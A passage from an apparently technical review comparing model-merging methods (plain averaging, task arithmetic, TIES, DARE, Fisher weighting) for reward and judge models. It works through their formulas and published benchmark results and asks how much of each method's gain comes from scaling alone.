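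TIES can therefore undo the shrinking that, according to WARM's theory, makes averaged reward models robust. This is an inference from the formulas, not a result from an experiment on reward models. Yadav and colleagues did measure the effect on weights. They grouped the weights of their eleven models by how many of the models had changed them strongly. After plain averaging, the merged change was small where only one model had done so and larger where several had. When they trimmed the changes and averaged only the surviving entries, the size was mostly the same in both cases.

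Real runs rarely leave a weight exactly unchanged, so the zeros in the example are unrealistic. Suppose instead that the changes are pure noise, and that each of six runs draws every change from the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The plain mean reduces the typical size of a merged change to σ/√6, or 0.41σ. TIES, keeping the usual largest 20% of each run's changes, discards every change smaller than 1.28σ. About 74% of the weights still have at least one surviving change, and the survivors are large. The typical merged change, counting the zeros, is about 1.6σ, so under this assumption TIES produces more noise than a single run.

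Trimming could instead remove memorisation if a run memorises its mislabelled pairs through very many small changes and learns real preferences through a few large ones, since TIES would keep only the top 20%. WARM's experiment with flipped labels could test this by merging the same reward models with TIES and with the plain mean, then counting how many of the wrong labels each merged model agrees with. If the toy model is right, the TIES merge should agree with more of them than the plain mean does.

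When the models hold different skills, though, a change found in only one model may be the skill one wants. TIES keeps all of that change, while the plain mean of three models keeps a third. Yadav and colleagues tested TIES by removing one part at a time. Counting the trimmed zeros in the average, which brings back the dilution, lowered the validation score from 74.5 to 72.6 on a set of T5 language models and from 70.7 to 67.5 on the eleven models, which had learned only small sets of scaling parameters. Leaving out the trimming or the vote lowered the score by at most 1.5 points. Excluding the zeros is thus among the most useful steps for models with different tasks, although it looks risky for reward models trained on the same data.

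### DARE keeps the mean and adds noise

DARE, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023, modifies task vectors before merging and can be combined with any of the methods above. *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) describes two steps. The first sets a random share p of the entries in each task vector to zero, and the second divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. The reasoning is that fine-tuning changes are highly redundant, so a model can lose most of them, and that sparser vectors interfere less with each other. The share p is typically high, and *EMR-MERGING* (2024), which proposes a rival method, gives 90% or even 99%.

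Take one entry of size δ. It becomes δ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, and zero otherwise. Its expected value is

(1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) = δ

and its variance is

(1 − p) × δ²/(1 − p)² − δ² = δ² × p/(1 − p)

The expected value is unchanged, but the added variance grows with the drop rate p in proportion to p/(1 − p), which is 1 at p = 0.5, 9 at p = 0.9 and 99 at p = 0.99.

In the example with p = 0.5, A's change to weight 2 becomes either 1.8 or 0 with equal probability. Averaging it with the zeros from B and C gives a merged change of 0.6 or 0, with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.3. With p = 0.9, the merged change would be 3.0 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The mean would still be 0.3, but the standard deviation would be 0.9.

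A language model still works after this because its output depends on many weights at once. If n weights contribute equally to a score and the network is close to linear, the noise in the score has a standard deviation of √(p/((1 − p)n)) relative to the total, which is 0.3% for a million weights and p = 0.9. A DARE merge of a large network with small changes should therefore behave much like the same merge without DARE.

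It is hard to see how the noise from DARE's random dropping could help when the reward models were trained on the same data. Reducing overlap between task vectors makes sense if they carry different skills. With three models and p = 0.9, two or more changes to the same weight survive together for only 2.8% of the weights. But when models share a task, averaging can cancel opposite changes to a weight only if both survive. If two runs changed a weight by 0.4 and −0.4, DARE with p = 0.5 leaves a merged change of 0 in only half of all draws and 0.4 or −0.4 in the rest.

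DARE also draws its random mask only once, before the merge, so any errors the mask introduces remain in the reward model, and a policy can learn to exploit them. A developer could build several merges with different masks and treat disagreement between their scores as a warning sign. But this loses the main advantage of merging, which is having only one model to run, and the disagreement would reflect the random masks more than gaps in the preference data.

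Early results for DARE with many models were poor. In 2024, *EMR-MERGING* tested it on eight RoBERTa models, each fine-tuned for a different task from the GLUE language benchmark, and concluded that DARE "generally fails" there. With task arithmetic and no dropping, the average of the eight scores was 0.667. It was 0.673 at a drop rate of 10%, 0.670 at 30%, 0.611 at 50%, 0.467 at 70% and 0.315 at 90%. The paper explains that random dropping can keep the changes from two or three models from overlapping, but not those from eight. This is partly supported by the expected overlap, since with eight models and a drop rate of 90%, two or more changes survive together for 19% of the weights.

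The scores may also have fallen because the surviving entries were never enlarged, so the task vectors simply shrank. At a drop rate of 70%, the scores on all eight tasks are close to those the same paper reports for task arithmetic without dropping at λ = 0.1. The standard run used λ = 0.3, and dropping 70% of the entries without enlarging the rest would give an average scale of 0.3 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.09. However, the paper does describe the enlargement as part of DARE, and very strong noise might produce similar scores. Shrinkage also doesn't explain why a drop rate of only 10% lowered seven of the eight scores when DARE was combined with RegMean, a method that merges each layer by solving a least-squares problem on its inputs. The test is still weak evidence about how DARE behaves with correct rescaling.

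### How much of the gain comes from scale

The plain mean is task arithmetic with λ = 1/M, so any difference between their results comes from scale alone. Comparing both with TIES shows how much trimming and voting add. The table gives accuracies from Yadav and colleagues, except for the last two rows, which come from *EMR-MERGING*. The RoBERTa row is 100 times the average of the eight GLUE scores, two of which are correlations.

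| Models merged | Plain mean | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten BERT models, all trained on RTE | 59.9 | 71.8 | 72.2 |
| Ten BERT models, all trained on MRPC | 78.2 | 86.0 | 86.8 |
| Ten BERT models, all trained on WNLI | 56.3 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Seven T5-large models, different tasks | 59.6 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| Eight small vision models, different tasks | 65.8 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| Eight RoBERTa models, different tasks | 51.3 | 66.7 | 64.0 |
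| Thirty vision models, different tasks | 42.5 | 48.9 | 37.5 |

The first three rows (RTE, MRPC and WNLI, which are small language tasks in GLUE) are the closest to merging reward models, because all ten models in each row had learned the same task. TIES clearly beats the plain mean on RTE and MRPC, but task arithmetic does almost as well as TIES on those two and slightly better on WNLI. On RTE, scale accounts for 11.9 points of TIES's 12.3-point lead over the plain mean.

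Even this comparison may overstate how much the elaborate methods would help with reward models. The ten models came from a public repository, so the people who trained them probably used different settings. On RTE, a prediction ensemble of the ten reached 70.8%, about 11 points more than their plain mean. In WARM, the ensemble and the mean were almost equally accurate. The BERT models were evidently too far apart for the plain mean to work well, so the elaborate methods had much more room to improve on it than they would with reward models trained to WARM's recipe.

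When the tasks differ, TIES scores 3.5 or 3.6 points higher than task arithmetic in two of the rows and lower in the other two. With thirty models, it scores below the plain mean. A plausible reason is that at least one of the thirty task vectors still changes nearly every weight after trimming, so TIES adds full-sized changes almost everywhere. *EMR-MERGING* did not test this explanation.

### A test on a small decision model

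The most thorough comparison of these methods is by Khan and colleagues at Intel. Their model, Laya, reads a text once and scores each of several options, which makes it similar to a reward model, although it is not one. It has 421 million parameters, and fine-tuning it takes about five minutes on one graphics card, so they could evaluate 156 models.

The experiments used a general version of Laya, trained on 2,818 synthetic examples four times with different random seeds, and specialists trained on the same examples plus some extra ones. The four specialists in the main tests each learned one skill: coping with misleading option names, using a set of twelve labels for personnel requests, ignoring instructions planted in the text, or handling long inputs full of padding. For each skill, the tests measured how much of the specialist's gain over the general version a merged model kept, where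 100% means that it matches the specialist. They also measured accuracy on 743 general questions.

| Combination of the four specialists | Share of gains kept | Change in general accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean (λ = 0.25) | 52% | +1.7 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | 75% | +1.1 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 42% | −9.0 |
| TIES, keeping 20%, λ = 1 | 64% | +1.5 |
| TIES, keeping 20%, λ = 1.5 | 76% | +1.1 |
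| DARE, p = 0.9, λ = 0.25 | 51% | +1.5 |
| DARE, p = 0.9, λ = 1 | 38% | −9.5 |
| Ensemble averaging the predictions | 28% | +2.0 |
| Ensemble using the most confident member | 54% | +2.4 |
| One model trained on all the data (two runs) | 116–120% | +0.3 to +0.9 |

With its usual settings, TIES kept more of the skills than the plain mean. But task arithmetic with λ = 0.5 kept as much as the best TIES merge, at the same general accuracy, so scale again explains most of what TIES gained. Khan and colleagues picked λ and the best TIES settings on the test questions, so both figures are probably a little high. The 12-point gap between the plain mean and standard TIES is also not large compared with chance variation. Replacing one specialist with a copy trained from another seed moved the share kept by the plain mean by up to 8 points.

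They tested the parts of TIES separately too. Voting on signs without trimming kept 59% of the gains, and trimming without voting kept 31%.

DARE made almost no difference at either scale, as the variance formula predicts for a large network with small changes. Khan and colleagues had written down beforehand that, according to the theory behind DARE, dropping entries should recover at least 3 of the points of general accuracy lost at λ = 1. In the best case, accuracy fell by another 0.4 points. When they left out the rescaling at p = 0.9, the merged model kept only 22% of the gains and general accuracy returned to about the general model's level, as expected from shrinking the task vector to a tenth of its size.

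The collapse at λ = 1 may have little to do with conflicts between skills. Khan and colleagues measured each task vector from one run of the general model, so adding four of them in full gives

general + Σ(specialist − general) = Σ specialists − 3 × general

If each run has independent noise of the same size, the variance of the noise in this sum is 4 + 9 = 13 times that of a single run. At λ = 0.5 the factor is 2, and at λ = 0.25 it is 1/4. This fits the pattern in the table and would explain why DARE could not help, since DARE leaves the expected sum unchanged. Developers using task arithmetic can avoid the problem by measuring changes from the shared starting weights instead of from another fine-tuned reward model.

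By comparing the same specialist across seeds, Khan and colleagues estimated that only about 3% of a task vector's squared length came from the skill and the rest was noise from the training run. This matters to the worry about TIES, because most of what it restores to full size would then be noise. It did no visible harm in their test, where general accuracy after standard TIES was within 0.2 points of the plain mean's. On 156 customer tickets in mixed languages, unlike anything in the training data, TIES got about four fewer right than the general model and the plain mean got about one fewer, a difference too small to support a conclusion. But these tests did not search for inputs that the models misjudge, as an optimiser does, and an optimiser may be able to exploit noise that hardly affects accuracy on a fixed set of questions.

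The ensembles show the same trade-off. Averaging the specialists' predictions kept only 28% of the skills, while picking the most confident specialist for each question kept 54%. Khan and colleagues suggest that when only one member has a skill, the others outvote it. When reward models are trained for the same purpose, however, the developer usually wants the odd one out to be outvoted.

Khan and colleagues applied TIES and DARE to the specialists but not to models that differed only in their seed. For those models, they report results only for the plain mean. Averaging the four general models changed accuracy by +0.3 points (95% interval −0.6 to +1.3), although pairs of them disagreed on 9.5% of decisions on average. The data are also synthetic, a language model labeled them, and all the models share one base.

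### Models that suit one method may not suit another

*Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reward models that merge well with one method may not merge well with another, so a developer may need to test a pool of them separately for each method. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a vision model on each of 20 image classification tasks and merged all 190 pairs with five methods, including the plain mean, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. For each pair they computed 28 measures of similarity, such as the angle between the task vectors and the distance between the gradients of the two models' losses. For each method they then fitted a weighted sum of these measures to predict how much accuracy the merged model would keep.

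To test the predictions, they took each of the 20 tasks in turn, left out every pair that involved it and fitted the weights on the remaining pairs. The correlations between predicted and actual results ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, so even the best predictor explained only about half of the variation. The most important measures also differed between methods. Two methods shared 64% of their top five measures on average, and some pairs of methods shared only 40%. Some measures predicted success under one method and failure under another. Similar gradients were the most consistent predictor of success.

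Zhou and colleagues studied only models trained on different tasks, whereas reward models trained on the same preferences should already have fairly similar gradients. If their finding also applies to reward models, the order in which WARM added its ten models may not suit TIES or DARE, even though it worked for the plain mean. A fair comparison would let each method choose its own models from the pool, using the same held-out data.

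## Merging a reward model with models that have other skills

Task arithmetic, TIES and DARE should be most likely to beat a plain average when the merged models have different skills. For example, a developer might have a reward model trained on general conversation and want it to judge mathematics, code or answers about pictures. Expert preference data for these fields are expensive, but language models already tuned for them are often free to download.

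### Adding mathematics or code

*DogeRM* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) merged a general reward model with language models tuned on mathematics or code. All of these models started from Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B. The reward model was trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers to general prompts, with ratings from GPT-4.

The two kinds of model have different output layers, so Lin and colleagues averaged only the layers that both models share and kept the reward model's output head:

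θ(merged) = λ·θ(skill) + (1 − λ)·θ(reward)

Their main results use λ = 0.35, which keeps 65% of the change from reward training and adds 35% of the change from the mathematics or coding data. The head stays the same, although its input features have changed. The mathematics models were not trained to score answers, so the formula does not guarantee that adding their changes will raise the scores of correct solutions.

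In practice they did. The table gives preference accuracy on five parts of RewardBench. The last column gives the share of grade-school math problems in GSM8K that LLaMA-2-7B-chat answered correctly when the reward model picked the best of its 16 answers.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Code | Mathematics | GSM8K, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmerged | 95.8 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 78.9 | 68.2 | 35.3 |
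| With MetaMath (mathematics) | 95.8 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 85.7 | 79.6 | 40.7 |
| With MAmmoTH (mathematics) | 96.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 84.1 | 85.2 | 40.5 |
| With a coding model | 96.1 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 84.3 | 71.8 | not tested |

The mathematics models raised accuracy on mathematics much more than the coding model did. But all three models raised accuracy on code by about the same amount, so knowledge of programming can't be the whole reason for that gain. Merging might instead help by moving the reward model partway back towards LLaMA-2. Interpolating the reward model with plain LLaMA-2 would test this, but Lin and colleagues don't report that comparison.

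*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a similar test on a reward model that scores computer-generated pictures. The merge there is

θ(merged) = (1 − λ)·θ(base) + λ·θ(reward)

which only shrinks the change from reward training. The aim was to preserve visual reasoning. Merges at intermediate values of λ had higher preference accuracy than a straight line between the two endpoints would predict, but they did not improve on the reward model itself. They did not improve visual understanding either. If the same holds for text, the gains in *DogeRM* came from something the other models had learned, perhaps a general ability to follow steps of reasoning.

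Choosing λ requires a small set of preference pairs from the new field, and a developer could fine-tune the reward model on those pairs instead of merging. Lin and colleagues tried this with the mathematics pairs from Auto-J Eval, another preference benchmark. Accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs rose only from 68.2% to 68.7%, and the best-of-16 result did not improve.

Merging the reward model with both MAmmoTH and the coding model also worked. With weights of 0.6 for the reward model and 0.2 for each of the others, accuracy was 85.2% on mathematics and 83.0% on code. GSM8K accuracy was 39.5%, about one percentage point below the merge with MAmmoTH alone.

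### Large accuracy gains and small selection gains

Merging with MAmmoTH raised accuracy on the mathematics pairs by 17.0 points and merging with MetaMath raised it by 11.4, yet both improved best-of-16 selection by just over 5 points. The mismatch was larger when Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with models based on Mistral-7B. Accuracy on the mathematics pairs rose from 55.0% to 85.0%, but the share of GSM8K problems solved rose only from 44.2% to 46.6%.

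The way RewardBench builds its mathematics pairs may partly explain why the gain was 30 points on pairs but only 2.4 on best-of-16 selection, though this is a conjecture. In each pair, the preferred answer is a reference solution and the rejected one is a wrong solution written by GPT-4. A reward model that favours GPT-4's style will get many of these pairs wrong, and a merge that weakens this bias will raise accuracy without improving the model's judgement of mathematics. In best-of-16, one model writes all the answers, so weakening the bias helps much less.

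On MBPP, a set of simple programming problems, merging with the coding model left the best-of-16 result at 17.2%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a low ceiling, since even a perfect judge could not have raised the result much. They sampled the programs at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the 16 attempts very similar.

The merges also lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 3.1 points on the hard chat pairs and by 0.7 to 1.1 on the safety pairs. These losses are small, but some of the hard chat pairs come from a dataset designed to mislead model judges, and they are probably the closest pairs in RewardBench to the answers an optimiser would find. The Mistral merge, however, improved on hard chat and lost accuracy on safety, so the evidence doesn't show that adding a skill generally makes a reward model easier to fool.

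### What happens as the coefficient grows

Lin and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Accuracy fell when λ was large, and they recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5, where 0.5 is the plain average. A decline above 0.5 is unsurprising, because at λ = 1 the shared layers contain nothing from the reward training, and the head receives features from a network it was never trained with.

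As λ increased, the average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers first grew and then shrank on the mathematics pairs. On the code pairs it shrank throughout, even though moderate values of λ made the ranking more accurate. In reinforcement learning, this shrinkage could make a policy seem to exploit the reward less on coding prompts only because the policy had changed less during training.

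The study doesn't show whether that happens, because it includes no reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work, citing limited computing resources and the training's sensitivity to its settings. They also didn't test TIES or other advanced merging methods.

### Adding images: five methods compared

The same four researchers later compared the advanced methods directly in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They combined a text-only reward model with a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text. They wanted a reward model that could judge answers about a picture without training on preferences about pictures.

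Li and colleagues merged a reward model, Tulu-2.5-RM, with a vision-language model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. The vision-language model consists of an image encoder, a language model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), and an adapter that passes on information about the image. The reward model and this language model both started from Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues merged the language layers, kept the encoder and adapter from the vision-language model, and kept the head from the reward model.

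They tested preference accuracy on VL-RewardBench, which has 1,250 pairs of answers to questions about images. They also tested best-of-8 selection on TextVQA, which has 5,000 questions about text in pictures, and on MMMU-Pro, which has harder multimodal questions. MMMU-Pro has a standard version and a vision version, in which the question is part of the image. The unmerged vision-language model generated all the answers.

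| Judge | VL-RewardBench | TextVQA | MMMU-Pro, standard | MMMU-Pro, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 48.2 | 29.2 | 18.4 |
| Vision-language model | 42.9 | 46.4 | 28.8 | 19.8 |
| Text reward model | 38.9 | 42.6 | 29.8 | 21.4 |
| Text reward model with image descriptions | 43.8 | 43.2 | 30.9 | 23.4 |
| Linear merge | 51.0 | 54.7 | 27.8 | 22.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 57.9 | 59.0 | 31.0 | 22.7 |
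| TIES | 56.2 | 64.2 | 29.1 | 22.6 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 59.7 | 58.8 | 30.3 | 22.4 |
| DARE with TIES | 57.4 | 57.3 | 31.6 | 22.0 |

On VL-RewardBench, both original models did worse than random guessing, and every merge did better than either. Four of the merges matched or beat the 90-billion-parameter version of the vision-language model, which scored 56.2%. The merged models also used the images. Without the image, the accuracy of DARE with task arithmetic fell from 59.7% to 44.5%. Most of that loss was on pairs that test whether an answer describes something absent from the image.

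MMMU-Pro provides only weak evidence about the merging methods, because the differences are small and, on the standard version, the merged models did slightly better without an image. On the vision version, giving the text reward model a written description of each image worked better than any merge.

Li and colleagues conclude that the more advanced methods generally beat the simpler ones. The linear merge is last on VL-RewardBench and last among the merges on TextVQA, but it also differs from the other merges in ways other than its algorithm.

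### How much of the lead comes from the coefficients

Write τ(instruct) for the change from Llama-3.1-8B to the language model inside the vision-language model, and τ(reward) for the change from reward training. Apart from a difference in how they treat the token embeddings, the two simplest merges are then

linear: θ₀ + λ·τ(instruct) + (1 − λ)·τ(reward)

task arithmetic: θ₀ + λ·τ(instruct) + λ·τ(reward)

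At λ = 0.5 both merges give the plain mean. The validation results confirm this, with scores of 49.0% and 49.3%, a difference of one pair out of 400.

Li and colleagues tried every λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for both the linear merge and task arithmetic. On the validation pairs, λ = 0.3 worked best for the linear merge and λ = 1 for task arithmetic. The linear merge in the table therefore contains 30% of τ(instruct) and 70% of τ(reward), while task arithmetic contains all of both. Neither method trims, votes or drops anything, so the 6.9-point gap between them on VL-RewardBench must come from the coefficients, with perhaps a small contribution from the embeddings. That gap is about four fifths of the 8.7 points between the linear merge and the best method.

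The remaining 1.8 points are the difference between task arithmetic and DARE with task arithmetic. With 1,250 pairs, an accuracy near 58% has a standard error of 1.4 points, so this difference may well be due to chance. TIES, which uses trimming and voting, scored 1.7 points below task arithmetic.

Scale could explain up to 6.9 points, but it may explain much less, because the balance between the two changes also differs. Llama's developers froze the language model while they trained the adapter, so the adapter was fitted to layers that contain all of τ(instruct). Cutting τ(instruct) to 30% may have made the image information harder to use. Li and colleagues found that moving λ between 0.5 and 1 had no significant effect on VL-RewardBench with DARE and task arithmetic, and that the linear merge did best on that benchmark at a middle value of λ. Both results suggest that the plain mean would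 have scored well above 51.0%, and that the linear merge lost mainly because the balance chosen using the validation pairs was poor.

The search over scale seems to have had no effect for TIES. Li and colleagues tried λ = 0.5, 0.7 and 1 with four trimming levels, and the validation scores at 0.5 and 1 were identical at every level. This would happen if the merging software divided the result by the sum of the coefficients, which cancels a λ that both models share. In that case, the search could tune the scale of the task arithmetic and DARE merges but not the TIES merge.

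The validation set was also too small to separate most of the settings. With 400 pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, and every linear and TIES setting scored between 46.5% and 54.3%. Task arithmetic with λ = 0 adds neither model's weight changes, leaving the base model with a head taken from another model, yet it tied with λ = 1 at 55.3%. The tie was broken by another 100 pairs, on which λ = 1 did better. The DARE results were somewhat clearer, with scores from 54.5% to 58.0% at λ = 1 and mostly lower scores at λ = 0.5. This is weak evidence for a larger λ, but it hardly supports a ranking of five methods.

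### A second reward model reverses the ranking

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with Tulu-3-RM, a reward model with the same base but different preference data.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | TextVQA, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| Tulu-3-RM alone | 43.0 | 27.4 |
| Linear merge | 51.5 | 45.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 63.7 | 36.0 |
| TIES | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 65.4 | 36.1 |
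| DARE with TIES | 63.2 | 56.9 |

TIES had the highest preference accuracy of the five merges on VL-RewardBench but was by far the worst at selecting answers. With the first reward model, it had been the best at selecting answers on TextVQA. A developer who chose a method by its VL-RewardBench accuracy would have picked TIES, whose selected answers scored 20 points below randomly chosen ones. The standard error with 5,000 questions is about 0.6 points, so the sampling of questions can't explain the gap.

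Even mild selection, picking the best of 8 answers, gave worse answers than no selection. Li and colleagues report results for only this one value of N, so they cannot show the rise and fall in quality that is usual in reward hacking.

Tulu-3-RM on its own had almost the same failing, and TIES preserved nearly all of it. This fits the worry that TIES keeps at full size what only one model learned, including its mistakes. Two other results fit less well. Task arithmetic at λ = 1 also contains the whole of τ(reward), yet it did better than TIES. DARE with TIES votes on signs in the same way as TIES, yet it beat random choice. However, that merge used a single random mask, which dropped 80% of each change. Another mask might have given a different result, so this evidence doesn't show that DARE fixed the failing.

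Li and colleagues publish scores for four hand-picked examples, which show how much the choice of coefficients can change the gap between rewards. On a question about what is still on a tray, the linear merge based on Tulu-2.5-RM scored the correct answer 0.23 points above the incorrect one, while task arithmetic scored it 1.92 points above, a gap more than eight times as large. In another example from the same reward model, a description of a football match, task arithmetic's gap was almost six times as large. Four hand-picked examples can't establish an average, and in one of the two from Tulu-3-RM task arithmetic gave the smaller gap. Still, a reinforcement learning experiment that used one KL coefficient for all five merges could easily end up comparing their reward scales. Li and colleagues ran no such experiment, for the same reasons they had given in *DogeRM*.

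### Merging two judges

A third comparison of methods uses language models that write out their judgments. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct to grade single answers from 1 to 5 and another to choose the better of two answers. Both write an explanation before their verdict, so they are not reward models in the narrow sense, but developers use them for similar purposes. Merging the two produced one model that could do both tasks.

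Kim and colleagues tried six methods on eight benchmarks. One of the methods, SLERP, scales both sets of weights to the same length before mixing them. They measured grading by its correlation with grades from GPT-4 or human judges, and choosing by how often the model picked the preferred answer. The last column is the mean of the other two, with the correlation multiplied by 100.

| Merge | Grading (mean correlation) | Choosing (mean accuracy) | Combined |
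|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.652 | 78.1 | 71.6 |
| SLERP | 0.649 | 77.4 | 71.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.582 | 78.9 | 68.6 |
| TIES | 0.614 | 78.6 | 70.0 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.655 | 78.5 | 72.0 |
| DARE with linear | 0.660 | 78.4 | 72.2 |

The combined figures differ from the published averages, which include only one of the four grading benchmarks. DARE with the linear merge comes first in both. Its lead over the linear merge alone is 0.008 in correlation and 0.4 points in accuracy, which is close to zero, about as DARE's variance formula would predict. Task arithmetic leads TIES by 0.4 points on choosing, but all six methods are within 1.5 points of each other there. One of the four benchmarks has only 221 pairs, so a different result on 12 pairs would move its score by more than 5 points.

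The methods differ more on grading, where task arithmetic scores lowest. This is odd, because Kim and colleagues' formula for task arithmetic uses the coefficients α and 1 − α. These add up to 1, so the starting weights cancel and the formula reduces to the linear merge. With the same α, the two methods' scores in the table should differ only through random variation in the generated text, and a gap of 0.07 in correlation seems too large for that. Most likely, the runs used different coefficients, in which case this comparison also mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the scale.

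Kim and colleagues found that their task arithmetic merge often gave invalid verdicts, such as a number when the task was to choose between two answers. Overly large weight changes could cause this. The same damage in a reward model would not show up as invalid output, because the model's head always returns a number.

They used DARE again for a larger version based on Mixtral-8x7B, but did not repeat the comparison because of its cost. They list λ = 1.95 for that merge, so the scaling may also have contributed to its results.

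### Combining skills compared with averaging copies

Kim and colleagues also tested whether their gain came from combining two skills or just from averaging two models. They merged pairs of models trained on the same task with different random seeds. Merging two graders lowered the mean correlation with GPT-4 from 0.539 to 0.517, and merging two choosers lowered mean accuracy from 72.6% to 72.2%. Merging a grader with a chooser raised the correlation to 0.61 or 0.62 (the paper gives two scores for one benchmark) and the accuracy to 73.5%.

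The merge also did better than one model trained on both tasks together. Its advantage on choosing was 0.4 points with Mistral and 3.9 with Mixtral. For Laya, however, Khan and colleagues found that training on all the data clearly beat every merge, so merging isn't always better.

Kim and colleagues conclude that merging helped because it combined the two formats, not because of an ensemble effect. Their results support this for agreement with other judges on a fixed set of answers. The results don't contradict WARM, however, because WARM's advantage hardly showed in preference accuracy either.

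## Fisher-weighted averaging applied to preference models

Fisher-weighted averaging, or Fisher merging, estimates how much each reward model's scores depend on each weight and uses that estimate to set the model's share of the average for that weight. TIES instead treats larger changes as more important, but a reward model's scores can depend heavily on a weight that training hardly changed and very little on one that it changed a lot.

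### Each model as a belief about the weights

Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, treat a trained model as a belief about the right weights. The belief is a Gaussian (a normal distribution) centred on the model's own weights θᵢ, and its precision Fᵢⱼ sets how quickly the probability falls as weight j moves away from the model's value. The merge multiplies the beliefs of all M models and takes the peak of the product. For a single weight j, this means minimising

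Σ λᵢFᵢⱼ(θⱼ − θᵢⱼ)²

where λᵢ is an optional coefficient for model i as a whole. Setting the derivative to zero gives

θⱼ(merged) = Σ λᵢFᵢⱼθᵢⱼ / Σ λᵢFᵢⱼ

If all the precisions and coefficients are equal, the formula gives the plain mean. It needs no common θ₀ to subtract, so it would work directly on WARM's runs from three different checkpoints. Each merged weight also stays between the models' lowest and highest values for that weight, whereas task arithmetic with a large λ can overshoot that range.

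Matena and Raffel use the Fisher information, F, as the precision. For each weight, F is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of an output, with outputs drawn from the model's own predictions. Changing one weight by a small amount δ gives a KL divergence of about ½Fδ² between the old and new predictions. A weight with F near zero can therefore move with almost no effect on the predictions for the inputs used to compute F.

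The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Matena and Raffel keep only the diagonal, one number per weight, which ignores cases where a change in one weight compensates for a change in another. Multiplying the beliefs also treats them as independent evidence, although reward models for the same task usually learn from the same preference pairs. The Gaussian picture is therefore better seen as a motivation for the formula than as a description of such a merge.

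Estimating F on N examples takes about as much compute as training on N examples. For a BERT model on RTE, Matena and Raffel report that the whole procedure, including one evaluation of the merged model, takes a sixth of the compute of fine-tuning and about 46 times that of a plain mean. A developer can reuse the estimates in later merges, and a small sample may be enough. When Matena and Raffel merged an RTE model with one trained on MNLI, a larger task of the same kind, estimating F on 256 examples per model gave an accuracy of 72.7%, compared with 73.4% using the full training sets and 72.2% for the plain mean.

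### Measured gains over the plain mean

Matena and Raffel's test that most resembles a reward-model merge used five BERT models for each of three tasks (RTE, MRPC and the sentiment task SST-2). Fisher merging beat the plain mean on all three and roughly matched a prediction ensemble. But the models came from a public repository, as in the BERT test by Yadav and colleagues, so Fisher merging could probably improve more on the plain mean than it could with WARM's closely related runs.

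Fisher weighting made little difference in the other language tests. The merge of RTE and MNLI models scored 73.2% with Fisher weights and 72.2% without, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points across runs. With six other partner tasks, the difference ranged from −0.3 to +0.7 points. On three sets of scientific texts it was +0.3, +0.7 and −0.4 points, again within the spread across runs.

*Parameter Competition Balancing for Model Merging* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2024) later compared Fisher merging with newer methods. Its table gives average scores, and all the methods except the plain mean used validation data.

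| Models merged | Plain mean | Fisher | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten RoBERTa models, same task (average of four tasks) | 66.0 | 72.7 | 69.7 | 74.5 |
| Seven T5-base models, different tasks | 65.3 | 68.3 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Seven T5-large models, different tasks | 54.7 | 68.7 | 80.2 | 80.3 |
| Eight small vision models, different tasks | 65.8 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| Eight large vision models, different tasks | 79.6 | 82.2 | 84.5 | 86.0 |

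Fisher merging always beats the plain mean and always trails TIES. In the first row, the most relevant to reward models, it also beats task arithmetic. Nearly all of that lead comes from CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, and Fisher merging does worse than task arithmetic on RTE. The plain mean in this row scores below the single-model average of 69.1. Du and colleagues trained each model on a different 1,000 examples with random settings, which probably left the models too far apart to average well.

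No published work appears to have tested Fisher merging on reward models, and the closest comparison, by Li and colleagues, does not include it. The effect of Fisher weights on a reward model therefore has to be inferred from the formula.

### The Fisher value of a preference pair

Let D be the score margin, the first answer's score minus the second's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first answer wins with probability σ(D). The derivative of the log-probability with respect to weight j depends on which answer wins:

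first wins: (1 − σ(D)) × ∂D/∂θⱼ

second wins: −σ(D) × ∂D/∂θⱼ

Squaring both and averaging them with the model's own probabilities gives

[σ(1 − σ)² + (1 − σ)σ²] × (∂D/∂θⱼ)² = σ(1 − σ) × (∂D/∂θⱼ)²

because the two terms in the bracket share the factor σ(1 − σ) and what remains adds up to 1. The Fisher value is the average over pairs:

Fⱼ = average of σ(D)(1 − σ(D)) × (∂D/∂θⱼ)²

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the same formula for a reward model's final layer, where the derivative is the difference between the two answers' features. They use it to choose which pairs to send to human labellers. They compare a very uneven pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, because we learn little about either player from such a game.

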